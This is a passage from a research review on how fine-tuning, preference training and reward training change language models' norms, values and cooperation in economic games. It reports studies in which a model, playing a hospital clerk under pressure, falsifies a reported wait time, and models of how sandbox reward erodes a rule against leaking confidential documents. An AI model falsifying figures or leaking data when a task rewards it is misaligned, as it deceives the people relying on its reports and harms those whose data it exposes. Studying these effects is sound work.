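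KL is a less reliable guide to forgetting in other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reward training, but the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the reward-trained model retained more of its earlier abilities even though its outputs moved further in KL. Reward training can itself cause forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) trained models by imitation on the successful answers from a reinforcement learning run. Models that saw the answers in their original order forgot more than models that saw them shuffled.

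These studies mostly measured abilities, which a model can keep while losing its norms. Cho and colleagues came closer to measuring norms by testing responses to harmful requests. Task-reward training barely changed the average harmfulness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 4, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 0.83. But both supervised models started from the same 32-billion-weight model, and most of the reward-trained ones started from smaller models. The fairest comparison is between models with the same starting point. On the largest test, the starting model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of prompts, compared with 15.7% after reward training and 27.5% and 50.3% in the two supervised models. In this comparison, reward training weakened the norm, though much less than imitation did.

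Supervised fine-tuning teaches the demonstrator's style along with the skill. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, analysed a simple classifier that can give the same answer in several styles, such as "4" or "four". Imitating a teacher's preferred style was enough to cause errors on an earlier task, even though every demonstration was correct. Reward training left an even mix of styles unchanged. However, an even mix is a special case, because the equation from Sinha and colleagues also predicts no drift there.

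Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that when reward depends only on the final answer, nothing limits how far a model's written reasoning can depart from the conventions of human language. Supervised fine-tuning does impose a limit. In their experiments, reward training produced more drift than supervised fine-tuning on tasks the base model could not already do, and separate runs developed different ways of writing. This is compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' results, because a model that sometimes succeeds already has a nearby solution to reinforce, while one that has to discover a new way of solving the task may move much further.

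### A norm as a count of past rewards

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask how long a norm lasts when later training rewards breaking it. Their agent chooses between a task action and a conduct action. For example, an assistant asked to share a confidential document can send it or withhold it.

In their model, many copies of the agent face the same situation, and only those that take the rewarded action survive to be copied again. If the environment rewards the task action in 80% of rounds, a population that always takes it will die out in the first round that rewards conduct. The population grows fastest when 80% of the copies take the task action. A policy that counts past rewards can learn this proportion. After n encounters with a situation, k of which rewarded the task action, it takes that action with probability

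$$f = \frac{a + k}{a + b + n}$$

where a and b are imaginary observations that represent its starting disposition. Brennan and colleagues call it socialization when people supply the rewards.

Now suppose people have rewarded the conduct action in all h encounters, and developers then train the agent in a sandbox that rewards only the task. After m encounters there, the probability of a violation is

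$$f = \frac{a + m}{a + b + h + m}$$

With a = b = 1, this reaches one half when m = h, so it takes as many sandbox encounters to reverse the disposition as it took to form it. The first violation comes much sooner. The table gives the number of encounters after which at least one violation is more likely than not, if an evaluator checks one decision per encounter. It also includes a learner with short memory, which moves 10% of the way towards the latest rewarded action each time (λ = 0.1).

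| Memory | Encounters that rewarded conduct | Sandbox encounters to reversal | First violation likely after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every encounter counts | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Every encounter counts | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Every encounter counts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Short (λ = 0.1) | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Short (λ = 0.1) | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

The two measures differ because reversal depends on the current probability, while a first violation can come from any of many small chances. After 1,000 conduct encounters, the chance of a violation is about 1 in 1,000 at the first sandbox encounter, 2 in 1,000 at the second, and so on. These chances add up to roughly m²/2,000, which makes a violation more likely than not at about

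$$m = \sqrt{2 \times 1000 \times \ln 2} \approx 37$$

By then the agent still chooses conduct about 96% of the time. If people had kept rewarding conduct, another violation would have become likely only after about 1,000 more encounters.

Running many instances in parallel makes this worse because each has its own chance of violating the norm. With M instances, the time to a likely first violation falls by a factor of about √M. In the example, 100 instances would probably produce a violation within 4 encounters, and 1,000 would probably produce one at the first encounter. A single violation may be all that matters for a confidential document, but reversal is the more useful measure for a norm like saying thanks in a bug report, where nobody minds an occasional omission.

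This model covers only norms that conflict with the task, so it makes no prediction about a neutral comment header. It also differs from the KL formula on norms that reduce reward, because the counting policy depends on how often the environment rewards the task action but not on the size of the reward, which the KL formula does include. A fixed KL penalty stops the erosion at some level, while the counting policy keeps shifting for as long as the sandbox continues.

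### Small networks and memory

Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in 144 situations that differed in the value of the task and the seriousness of the rule. The networks encountered each situation about 139 times under rewards that stood for human judgment, then about 21 times in a sandbox. Some learned only from the newest observation, while others also kept training on their full history, a practice called replay.

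In situations where the simulated people never rewarded the task action, a network that predicted which action would earn reward violated the rule 12% of the time after the sandbox if it had full replay, compared with 13% for the counting policy. The same kind of network without replay violated the rule more than 97% of the time after only 3.5 sandbox encounters per situation. Both networks had equally deep socialization, so depth alone did not protect the weights. The network with replay mostly kept following the rule because it was still training on the old rewards while it learned the new ones.

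The training target mattered too. With replay, the network that predicted rewards came close to matching how often people rewarded each action. Networks that learned to repeat their own rewarded actions moved towards always choosing the action people rewarded more often. Imitation and reward training differ in a similar way, because imitation preserves the proportions of different actions while reward training favours the most rewarded one.

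### Which rules should be fixed?

A counting policy's probability of violating a rule falls but never reaches zero. Brennan and colleagues therefore compare it with a hard prohibition, which makes the task action unavailable whatever the agent experiences. Over 139 encounters in which people never reward the task action, a policy that starts undecided violates the rule 4.5 times on average, and one that starts with the equivalent of 10,000 observations in favour of conduct violates it 0.014 times. If any violation ends the whole deployment, 100 instances with that strong starting disposition have only a 25% chance of surviving, whereas instances under a prohibition would be certain to survive.

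The drawback of a prohibition is that reward training can't correct it if it is wrong. If people actually reward the task action in 5% of cases, a population with a prohibition dies out after 20 encounters on average. This result depends on the harsh assumption that an agent leaves no copies if it refuses a task people wanted done. When the penalty for refusing is smaller, as it usually would be for a commercial assistant, Brennan and colleagues find that always choosing conduct can be best even if people occasionally reward the task. This strengthens the case for fixed rules against leaking private data. It gives little support for fixed rules about conventions such as comment headers, because they vary between teams and breaking them does little harm.

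### From counts to language models

The counting policy keeps a separate record for each situation and is always given the action that would have earned reward. But training a language model on one situation changes its behaviour in others, and a model that always withholds documents gets little evidence that sending them would earn reward. The figures of 1,000 and 37 are therefore not estimates for any real model. The small networks do share weights across situations, but each situation was just a pair of numbers.

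Brennan and colleagues propose, but have not run, a test on an open-weight language model. The model would face tasks that conflict with a rule. Human evaluators would first decide which actions earn reward, and then a sandbox would reward only task completion. Other runs would reverse the order. The researchers would vary the length of each phase, the training target, and whether the model continues to train on its earlier experience. They would count the encounters before the first violation and before reversal, and check whether raising the value of the task makes violations more common. They also suggest testing a KL penalty towards the socialized model, which they expect to slow the sandbox's effect. Every task sets the rule against the goal, so the test would measure only how norms wear away when they hinder the task. Adding a courtesy that does not hinder it would also test whether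 neutral norms stay at their starting level.

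## What does training on human preferences change?

How much training on reward changes a model's habit depends on how much the habit raises or lowers a reply's reward. In preference training, that effect depends on raters' judgments, so it reflects what people approve of. People often do things they don't approve of. For example, a player whose partner has just cheated will often cheat back, but may still advise a friend in the same position to let it go.

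An account of what people do is descriptive, and an account of what they ought to do is normative. ("Normative" is broader here than in "normative layer" because it also covers textbook theories of rational choice.) Imitation teaches a model the descriptive account directly, and some of the normative one too, since human text is full of advice and disapproval. Preference training rewards only what raters approve of. This could weaken the model's knowledge of how people behave, or only change which account it uses by default.

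Most studies compare a base model with its final tuned version. These comparisons rarely separate the effect of raters' preferences from the effect of instruction tuning.

### Predicting players

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 such pairs on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller pitched a product of uncertain quality in each of 20 rounds, and the participant decided whether to buy it. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggled over a price and could walk away. The rest were ten-round matrix games, in which both players choose between two options at the same time. These included the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying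 the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. All the participants played against language models or moves that a model had produced, but none knew this for certain.

Each model read the rules and the history of a game up to a person's decision, and the researchers recorded how much probability it gave to each available answer. They calculated how well these probabilities correlated with people's decisions, and counted which model in each pair did better. They left out a pair if either model gave too little probability to the available answers, or if both predicted people poorly.

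| Setting | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models beat tuned models 213 to 22 across the four kinds of repeated game. The last two rows come from other datasets, where tuned models won 4.1 to 1 on matrix games that people played only once and 2.2 to 1 on choices between two gambles.

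Prompt format could have caused the difference in the repeated games. In the main comparison, base models received plain text, while tuned models received the chat format they were tuned on, which puts special markers around each turn. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format, on which base models had never trained. Both ratios are lower than the original 9.7 to 1, so format may explain some of the base models' advantage, but not all of it.

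In bargaining and negotiation, base models also beat tuned models 105 to 3 when prompts asked for a prediction of what a human would do, and 100 to 6 when prompts told the model to be selfish. So the tuned models were not losing simply because they reported what they would do themselves.

Among models with at least 14 billion weights, the median base model's correlation with people's decisions was much higher than its tuned counterpart's in bargaining (by 0.36) and negotiation (by 0.43). In the repeated matrix games, it was only 0.11 higher.

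### What tuned models miss

The base models' advantage appeared only after the players had interacted. In the first round of bargaining, tuned models predicted people better in 61 pairs and base models in 32. From the second round on, base models did better in 82 pairs and tuned models in 4. Negotiation and persuasion showed the same reversal. Shapira and colleagues think tuned models miss reciprocity, retaliation and concern for reputation, which raters would often not endorse.

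If so, the loss concerns norms directly. Someone who stops cooperating with a cheat, or turns down money because the split is insulting, is sanctioning the other player for being unfair. Raters who reward gracious answers may therefore be training models away from the behaviour people use to enforce norms of fairness. That would fit the finding that Llama-3.3-70B hardly ever paid to punish in the public goods game, although that experiment measured the model's own play and not its predictions.

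The evidence for retaliation is weaker. Shapira and colleagues leave open which part of repeated play gives base models their advantage, and the gap in correlation was smallest in the matrix games, where retaliation is easiest to see. Base models are also good at continuing patterns, which could help them in the persuasion game, where the prompt includes the buyer's earlier choices. But repetition can't explain the bargaining result. Accepting an offer ends the game, so every earlier response in the prompt is a refusal, and a model that just repeated those responses would always predict refusal.

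Shapira and colleagues explain the loss with the formula for training under a KL penalty, in which behaviour that raters dislike becomes exponentially less likely. But a general dislike of harsh moves wouldn't lower the correlation between the model's predictions and people's decisions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that people refuse to cooperate 80% of the time after a betrayal and 20% of the time otherwise, and that training multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(−2) in both situations. Its predictions fall to 35% and 3%, which are bad estimates but separate the two situations as well as before, so the correlation stays the same. For the correlation to fall, training must have made the model worse at distinguishing players who have been betrayed from those who haven't. It could do that by penalising retaliation more than other refusals, or by making the model less responsive to the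 history for an unrelated reason.

The tuned models' success in one-shot games has a different explanation. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. People's choices in the one-shot games followed it fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62, and tuned models' predictions correlated with it more strongly (0.41 on average) than base models' did (0.28). However, the equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual betrayal, which few raters would consider kind. The one-shot result therefore suggests that tuning moved models towards textbook answers, but it is little evidence of whether tuning moved them towards socially approved ones. Preference training could do both, because raters reward correct answers as well as gracious ones.

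This mixture of wins and losses is evidence against general damage, because a model that had forgotten how people behave should have done worse everywhere.

### A broader test of human-likeness

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested a much wider range of behaviour. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains complete transcripts of experimental sessions with 208,021 participants, who gave almost 26 million responses in hundreds of experiments. In one experiment, participants saw letter strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was a real word. The researchers measured the probability that models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families assigned to each participant's responses.

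Base models did better in almost every comparison. Their average advantage was 0.11 standard deviations (Cohen's d) over instruction-tuned models, 0.14 over reasoning models and 0.07 over models with added vision. These effects are small. If both models' scores form bell curves of equal width, an advantage of 0.11 means that a random score from the base model beats one from the tuned model about 53% of the time.

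Tuned models tend to give more of their probability to a single answer, and that alone could produce such a result. Suppose 70% of people choose option A. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 95% has a loss of 0.93. Both give A the higher probability, so both predict the choice correctly 70% of the time. If tuning had only increased the probability of each model's top answer, accuracy would have stayed the same. Binz and colleagues found that it fell too, so tuning must also have changed which answers received the highest probability.

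The gap has grown with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Base models became better at predicting people over the same period. Something about newer post-training seems to have widened the gap, but the comparison doesn't separate preference training from the other stages.

It is also weak evidence about norms in particular. Psych-201 includes economic games and moral dilemmas, but most of its experiments concern things like memory, word recognition and learning from payoffs. Tuned models did worse in every area, especially on language and reasoning tasks. A model can become less like people in some ways, such as getting worse at predicting who will mistake "bunkpunk" for a word, without losing any norm.

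Further training doesn't have to have this effect. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model with extra training on human responses from a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On tasks that were not part of its training, Centaur predicted people better by 0.28 standard deviations (with a standard error of 0.10), more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning. Because Centaur was trained to imitate people's choices, this result shows that a model can become more human-like after pretraining if people's behaviour is the target. It doesn't show whether training on approval could preserve human-like behaviour.

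### Which stage sets a model's values?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) separated imitation training from preference training in *Value Drifts*. They trained four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights and, at intervals during training, asked them 550 questions about 11 contested topics, such as whether to halt immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral.

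Instruction tuning quickly shifted the views the model expressed, in a direction that depended on the demonstrations. When researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, the neutral share rose by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. These shifts matched the leanings of the demonstrations, as GPT-4o classified 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. Neither dataset was designed to teach views on immigration.

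In a sample of the neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals, which Bhatia and colleagues trace to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained that model on human preferences, so fine-tuning on its answers may have passed on the preferences of GPT-3.5's raters. Instruction tuning may therefore reproduce the effects of earlier preference training, even though it works by imitation.

The researchers then applied three methods of preference training. PPO is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, DPO learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and SimPO is a simplified DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference. They used both standard preference data and pairs they made themselves, in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. The table shows how the share of supportive or opposing answers on immigration changed in Llama-3 3B.

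| Method | Standard data, support | Standard data, oppose | Pairs that favour support, support | Pairs that favour opposition, oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.10 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.15 | +0.02 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference data hardly change a model's values, because the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance. The KL formula predicts this, since a stance that earns no extra reward should stay as common as it was. The DPO results fit this prediction well, as pairs with contrasting stances moved the model about five times as far as the standard data did. On abortion, DPO with contrasting pairs could raise support by 0.84 or opposition by 0.90, nearly eliminating the neutrality the model had learned from instruction tuning.

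The results for PPO and SimPO fit less well. SimPO moved the model slightly further towards support with standard data than with pairs made to increase support. On climate change, standard data raised support by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. Both shifts are larger than the 0.15 that Alpaca caused on immigration, so "minimal" seems to understate them. The comparison between methods is also uneven, because DPO used a learning rate 20 times as high as the others. Some of the apparent difference between methods may come from the size of the training steps.

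A stance on immigration isn't a norm, if a norm is a behaviour that a community maintains. Bhatia and colleagues found that the answers in standard preference pairs differ mostly in length, tone and writing style. Many conventions of conversation, such as thanking people or softening a criticism, involve these features. Training on the same data could therefore change a model's manners without changing its politics, but these experiments didn't measure manners.

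### Custom against personal preference

Training on human approval doesn't always push a model towards following norms. Borah and colleagues used scenarios where a local custom conflicts with what someone would rather do, and found that tuning moved Llama and Qwen towards personal preference but Mistral and DeepSeek towards the custom.

The tuned models differed widely. On scenarios from one of the study's two sources, Llama favoured the personal preference over the custom 34% of the time and Mistral less than 1%. Mistral mostly favoured the custom even when both people in the scene preferred to ignore it. Borah and colleagues looked for an explanation in the developers' documentation. Meta describes training Llama on human preferences for helpfulness and safety, which may favour a person's own wishes, while Mistral's developers present their model mainly as a demonstration of fine-tuning.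 This is only a correlation across a few models, and the documentation doesn't reveal the training data. But it is plausible that raters value both respect for custom and respect for personal choice, and that a model favours whichever its developer's data reward more.

The study also asked models and 200 people in five countries what they would do in a situation and what most people would consider appropriate. Brazilians chose the personal preference 12 percentage points more often for themselves than as the appropriate option. South Africans chose it 7 points less often for themselves, and the gaps in the other three countries were smaller. Six tuned models chose it 33% of the time for themselves and 15% of the time as the appropriate option. Mistral's figures were 43% and 9%.

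So these preference-trained models did not describe only approved behaviour. They distinguished what one does from what is proper more sharply than the people did. We can't tell whether preference training sharpened the distinction, because the researchers didn't ask base models these two questions. A model's answer about what it would do also may not match what it does.

### Judging one way and choosing another

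*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared models' judgments with their choices. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital's administration office. The average emergency wait was 38 minutes, and a wait below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. Dana can report 38 minutes, enter 29, or ask for an extension. The model answers in two separate conversations, once saying what Dana should do and once acting as Dana. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2, judged that Dana should report honestly, but when acting as Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

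Each scenario has a twin without the pressure, here without the bonus and the threat to jobs. The measure is how much the pressure widens the gap between acting and judging:

$$E = (p_{\text{act}} - p_{\text{judge}}) - (p'_{\text{act}} - p'_{\text{judge}})$$

where p is the probability of the option that breaks the rule and the primes mark the twin. In 136 scenarios picked largely because the model sometimes broke the rule in them, the four probabilities were 0.44, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.16. Pressure therefore widened the gap from 0.12 to 0.18, or by 0.054 before rounding. That selection inflates the number. On a broader set of 586 scenarios, with single-letter answers for both judging and acting, E was only 0.018.

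OLMo-3's developers released a version from each stage of its training. After instruction tuning, E, the effect of pressure, was 0.015. Preference training with DPO made no detectable difference, changing E by −0.001 (95% interval from −0.006 to 0.005). Task-reward training added 0.004, which Reblitz-Richardson suspects reflects more confident answers in general. The effect of pressure therefore stayed under two percentage points, while a direct order to break the rule raised the model's probability of doing so about 50 points above its own judgment.

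DPO did change the model's behaviour when nothing was at stake. OLMo-3 leaned towards the rule-breaking option by 0.021 more when acting as the person in the scenario than when judging, and DPO raised this to 0.033. Tulu 3's lean rose by 0.017 at the same stage. These shifts are tiny, but it is odd that training on approval produced them at all. Perhaps raters reward answers that get things done, which the rule-breaking option usually does.

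OLMo-3's base model showed an E of 0.017, but only in a plain-text format that distorted the later versions' results, so it can't serve as a starting point for this comparison. Two tuned versions of the Llama 3.1 8B base model give a better clue to where the gap comes from. Meta's had an E of 0.028, while Ai2's, Tulu 3, had 0.001. Tulu 3 already had no detectable gap after instruction tuning. As with the stances on immigration, the decisive difference seems to arise before preference training, but Meta's and Ai2's recipes differ in too many ways to identify it.

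Both OLMo-3 and Meta's Llama were less likely to break the rule when they reasoned about what was at stake before choosing than when they restated the situation at similar length. Reblitz-Richardson then tested 264 scenarios, written by Claude and GPT models, in which following a written approval procedure would let someone else come to harm. Reasoning still made the models less likely to depart from the procedure. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, switched directly between obeying and departing in 44 of the scenarios, and in 42 of those it switched to obeying. Like the children who tapped a lid they thought it was silly to tap, these models can follow a stated rule even where it doesn't serve its purpose, although here the rule was in the prompt and the harm fell on someone else.

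### Stripping, selecting or replacing

Preference training is better described as selecting among the norms a model has learned than as removing them. A base model has learned how people behave and what they praise, including customs and their exceptions, and later training makes some of this more likely to appear in its output. If preference training removed norms, tuned models should have lost the ability to predict or describe what people do, but they have mostly kept it. They predict some human choices better than base models do and distinguish what people do from what they approve of, and Yu and colleagues found that the moral categories of base models were still present after tuning, though rearranged. Instruction tuning appears to do much of the selecting. Preference training then adjusts whatever differs between its paired answers, and the abortion results show that it can replace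 neutrality with support or opposition when the pairs contrast sharply enough.

Retaliation may be an exception. Tuned models predicted repeated games poorly even when the prompt asked what a human would do, which a change of default does not easily explain. Fine-tuning a base model and its tuned version on a small sample of human games could test this. If the tuned model quickly caught up, the knowledge was still in the model but unused. If it needed far more games than the base model, preference training had probably removed some of that knowledge.

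None of these studies tested an arbitrary convention such as the comment header. A rater choosing between two working programs may well prefer the one with tidy comments, which would encourage the model to write comments everywhere. But the rater isn't on the team and has no reason to care about its header. Preference training could then replace the team's convention with the rater's taste, and anyone measuring by the number of comments would see an improvement.

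## What does training on task success change?

A rater may reward a polite answer or a tidy comment, but an automatic check scores only the outcome. In theory, task-reward training should therefore strengthen norms that help a model succeed, weaken those that hinder it, and have less predictable effects on the rest. Most of the evidence comes from economic games, where cooperating means giving something up for others. People expect cooperation of one another and often punish those who don't cooperate, so it is a norm, though not an arbitrary convention like the comment header.

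### Six games, with and without reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models. In each pair, only one model reasons at length before it answers. Each model played six games 100 times.

Three of the games measure cooperation. In the public goods game, four players have 100 points each and either keep them or put them all into a pool, which is doubled and split equally among the four. A contribution of 100 points therefore returns 50 to the contributor and 50 to each of the others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, giving up 100 points brings the partner 200. In the dictator game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

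The other three games measure punishment. In one, the model is told that player B gained 30 points by taking from player C, who lost 50, and it can give up 6 points to remove 30 from B. In another, the model has given its partner 50 points and received nothing back, and it can again give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. In the ultimatum game, the model states the smallest share of 100 points it would accept, and both players get nothing if it refuses the offer.

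The table leaves out the ultimatum game. Apart from the share given away, the figures are counts out of 100.

| Models, without → with reasoning | Share given away | Cooperated, Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperated, public goods | Punished own partner | Punished as third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
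| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41% → 32% | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | fell | rose |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair and every cooperation game. Cooperation collapsed in the OpenAI and Google pairs but fell only a few points for Claude. DeepSeek-V3 already cooperated little in two of the three games, which left little room for a drop.

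Punishment did not follow this pattern. R1 always gave up 6 points to punish a theft from a stranger, and its minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game was 22 points, compared with 10 for V3. If reasoning training had simply made R1 selfish, it should have kept its points and accepted almost any offer.

GPT-4o's results also help explain why it never punished anyone in the sanctioning game. Here it nearly always punished a player who took points, but rarely punished a partner who failed to give. Free riding is a failure to give, so GPT-4o may not treat it as an offence worth paying to punish.

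Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game, without telling them in advance that there would be more than one round. Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time. The first kind earned 3,932 points on average and the second 740. (Each contribution adds 100 points to a group's total, so 40 contributions could add at most 4,000, and the earnings appear to be this gain.)

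In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while others gave. But the two models became more alike over time, as GPT-4o gave less and o1 gave more. So its partners' behaviour affected how much o1 gave. Cooperation in groups with two of each model fell from 57.5% to below 50%.

### Deliberation or training?

Li and Shirado also showed that GPT-4o can lose most of its cooperativeness without any further training, which weakens the obvious reading that training on task success removed a cooperative norm. They asked it to work through the public goods game in a set number of steps before choosing. Its cooperation rate was 0.96 without this instruction, fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and was 0.33 with fifteen. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 58%.

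In one example, GPT-4o clarified the objective, analysed cooperation, analysed defection, compared the outcomes, and then moved on to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The prompt hadn't told it to look after its own interests. It seems to have added that aim because step-by-step analyses of such games usually assume it. Leibo and colleagues regard weighing up options as a practice that people learn from their communities. On that view, GPT-4o was still imitating people, but the people were now economists. The reflection result may have a simpler cause, since asking someone to reconsider hints that their first answer was wrong.

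Task-reward training could therefore reduce cooperation just by getting a model to deliberate every time. To separate the effect of the training from the effect of deliberation, we would want to test a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off. The Claude pair comes close to this, because it is one model whose thinking can be turned on or off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed 99 times out of 100 with thinking off, even though it had been through whatever reasoning training Anthropic gave it, and 93 times with thinking on. In this family, neither the training nor the deliberation reduced cooperation much.

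The other pairs can't support a conclusion about training, because the models in each pair differ in more than reward. Li and Shirado assume from the close release dates that the models in each family share training data and algorithms, but OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1 seven months apart. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as separate descendants of one base model, so the difference between them includes everything DeepSeek did to either model after that.

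Li and Shirado think the whole pattern arose because preference training made the models generous, while reasoning techniques inspired by poker programs brought in a competitive outlook. The first claim is plausible, but the second is unconvincing because the problems used to train reasoning models, such as proofs and coding tasks, mostly have no opponent.

### What a single defection means

A model that defects in a one-shot game may still have the norm of cooperating. Nobody in the game can react to its move, and the prompt doesn't specify whether the aim is to score well or to behave well. A model trained on problems with right answers may well treat the game as another such problem.

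People often don't cooperate in such games either. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites meta-analyses in which people cooperated about 37% of the time in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas and contributed about 38% of their points in public goods games. The rates for o1, 16% and 20%, are lower than these, but GPT-4o's rates of 95% and 96% are much further from them. The comparison is rough because the payoffs in those studies varied. Still, GPT-4o's generosity seems more likely to have come from a later stage of training than from people's behaviour, in which case losing it would not mean losing a human norm.

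A harmony game, where cooperating is the best choice whatever the partner does, can help distinguish selfishness from careful attention to incentives. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested the reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 in this game. All three cooperated 100% of the time, unlike the non-reasoning models. In the main experiment, the reasoning models also tended to give more weight to the partner's strategy. Each model had only one run per condition in the harmony game, but the result suggests that reasoning makes models follow incentives more closely, whether those incentives favor cooperation or defection.

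### Do newer models show the same drop?

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds. Three pairs of models allow a comparison like Li and Shirado's. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

| Model | Overall | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
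|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 39.3 | 67.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 54.0 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 26.5 | 50.1 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.0 | 54.8 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.8 |

The large drop in cooperation did not recur. Thinking hardly affected overall cooperation in the Claude and Gemini models, and R1 cooperated more than V3, the reverse of Li and Shirado's result. But R1 was no better at reciprocating. It was slightly less likely than V3 to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated, and far more likely to cooperate with one that had just defected. Withholding cooperation is the only way to punish a partner in a two-player game of this kind, so R1's higher cooperation rate is partly a result of punishing defection less.

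Affonso concludes that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than reasoning ability does. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 and the other frontier models played only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano and the other cheaper models also played one another. Affonso also lists GPT-5 Mini and Nano as models without thinking, although they reason by default. The effect that Li and Shirado described could therefore partly explain the fall within OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. It can't explain all of it, because cooperation had already fallen to 15.1% with GPT-4.1 Nano, which doesn't reason by default.

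The last round of a game is especially informative because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten (61 games). Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten (72 games), compared with 10% to 20% typically for people. A one-shot test would presumably have classed Gemini 3 Pro as a defector, and a repeated one as a cooperator. Its cooperation depended on how others could react. Such reactions are how norms persist in a community, but a model has absorbed a norm only if it keeps following it without them, and only Claude did so.

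### One model at successive stages

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a before-and-after comparison. It tested seven families of small open models, using the versions released after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after a later stage of preference or reward training. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds. The prompts put the chance of another round at 99% and told the models to aim for long-run points.

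DeepSeekMath-7B, a mathematics model, provides the most direct evidence about task reward. Its last training stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same question. The reward was presumably for mathematics, though it may have come from a learned judge instead of an automatic check. Tülu 3 and Zephyr serve as comparisons because the last version the researchers tested of each had just been through DPO. The table averages over the payoff settings. In the common-pool game, cooperating means taking less of a resource that loses value as the group takes more.

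| Model and last stage tested | Game | Base | After instruction tuning | After last stage tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B, GRPO | Public goods | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, GRPO | Common pool | 91% | 59% | 22% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | Public goods | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | Common pool | 84% | 33% | 30% |
| Zephyr 7B, DPO | Public goods | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| Zephyr 7B, DPO | Common pool | 63% | 35% | 31% |

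After instruction tuning, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 contributed to the public good at almost the same rate. Reinforcement learning then eliminated nearly all of DeepSeekMath's remaining contributions, while DPO lowered Tülu 3's rate by only a few points. This is the best support for Li and Shirado's reading, because the same model became less cooperative during reward training. But instruction tuning, which is imitation, had already reduced contributions by about twice as much as reinforcement learning did.

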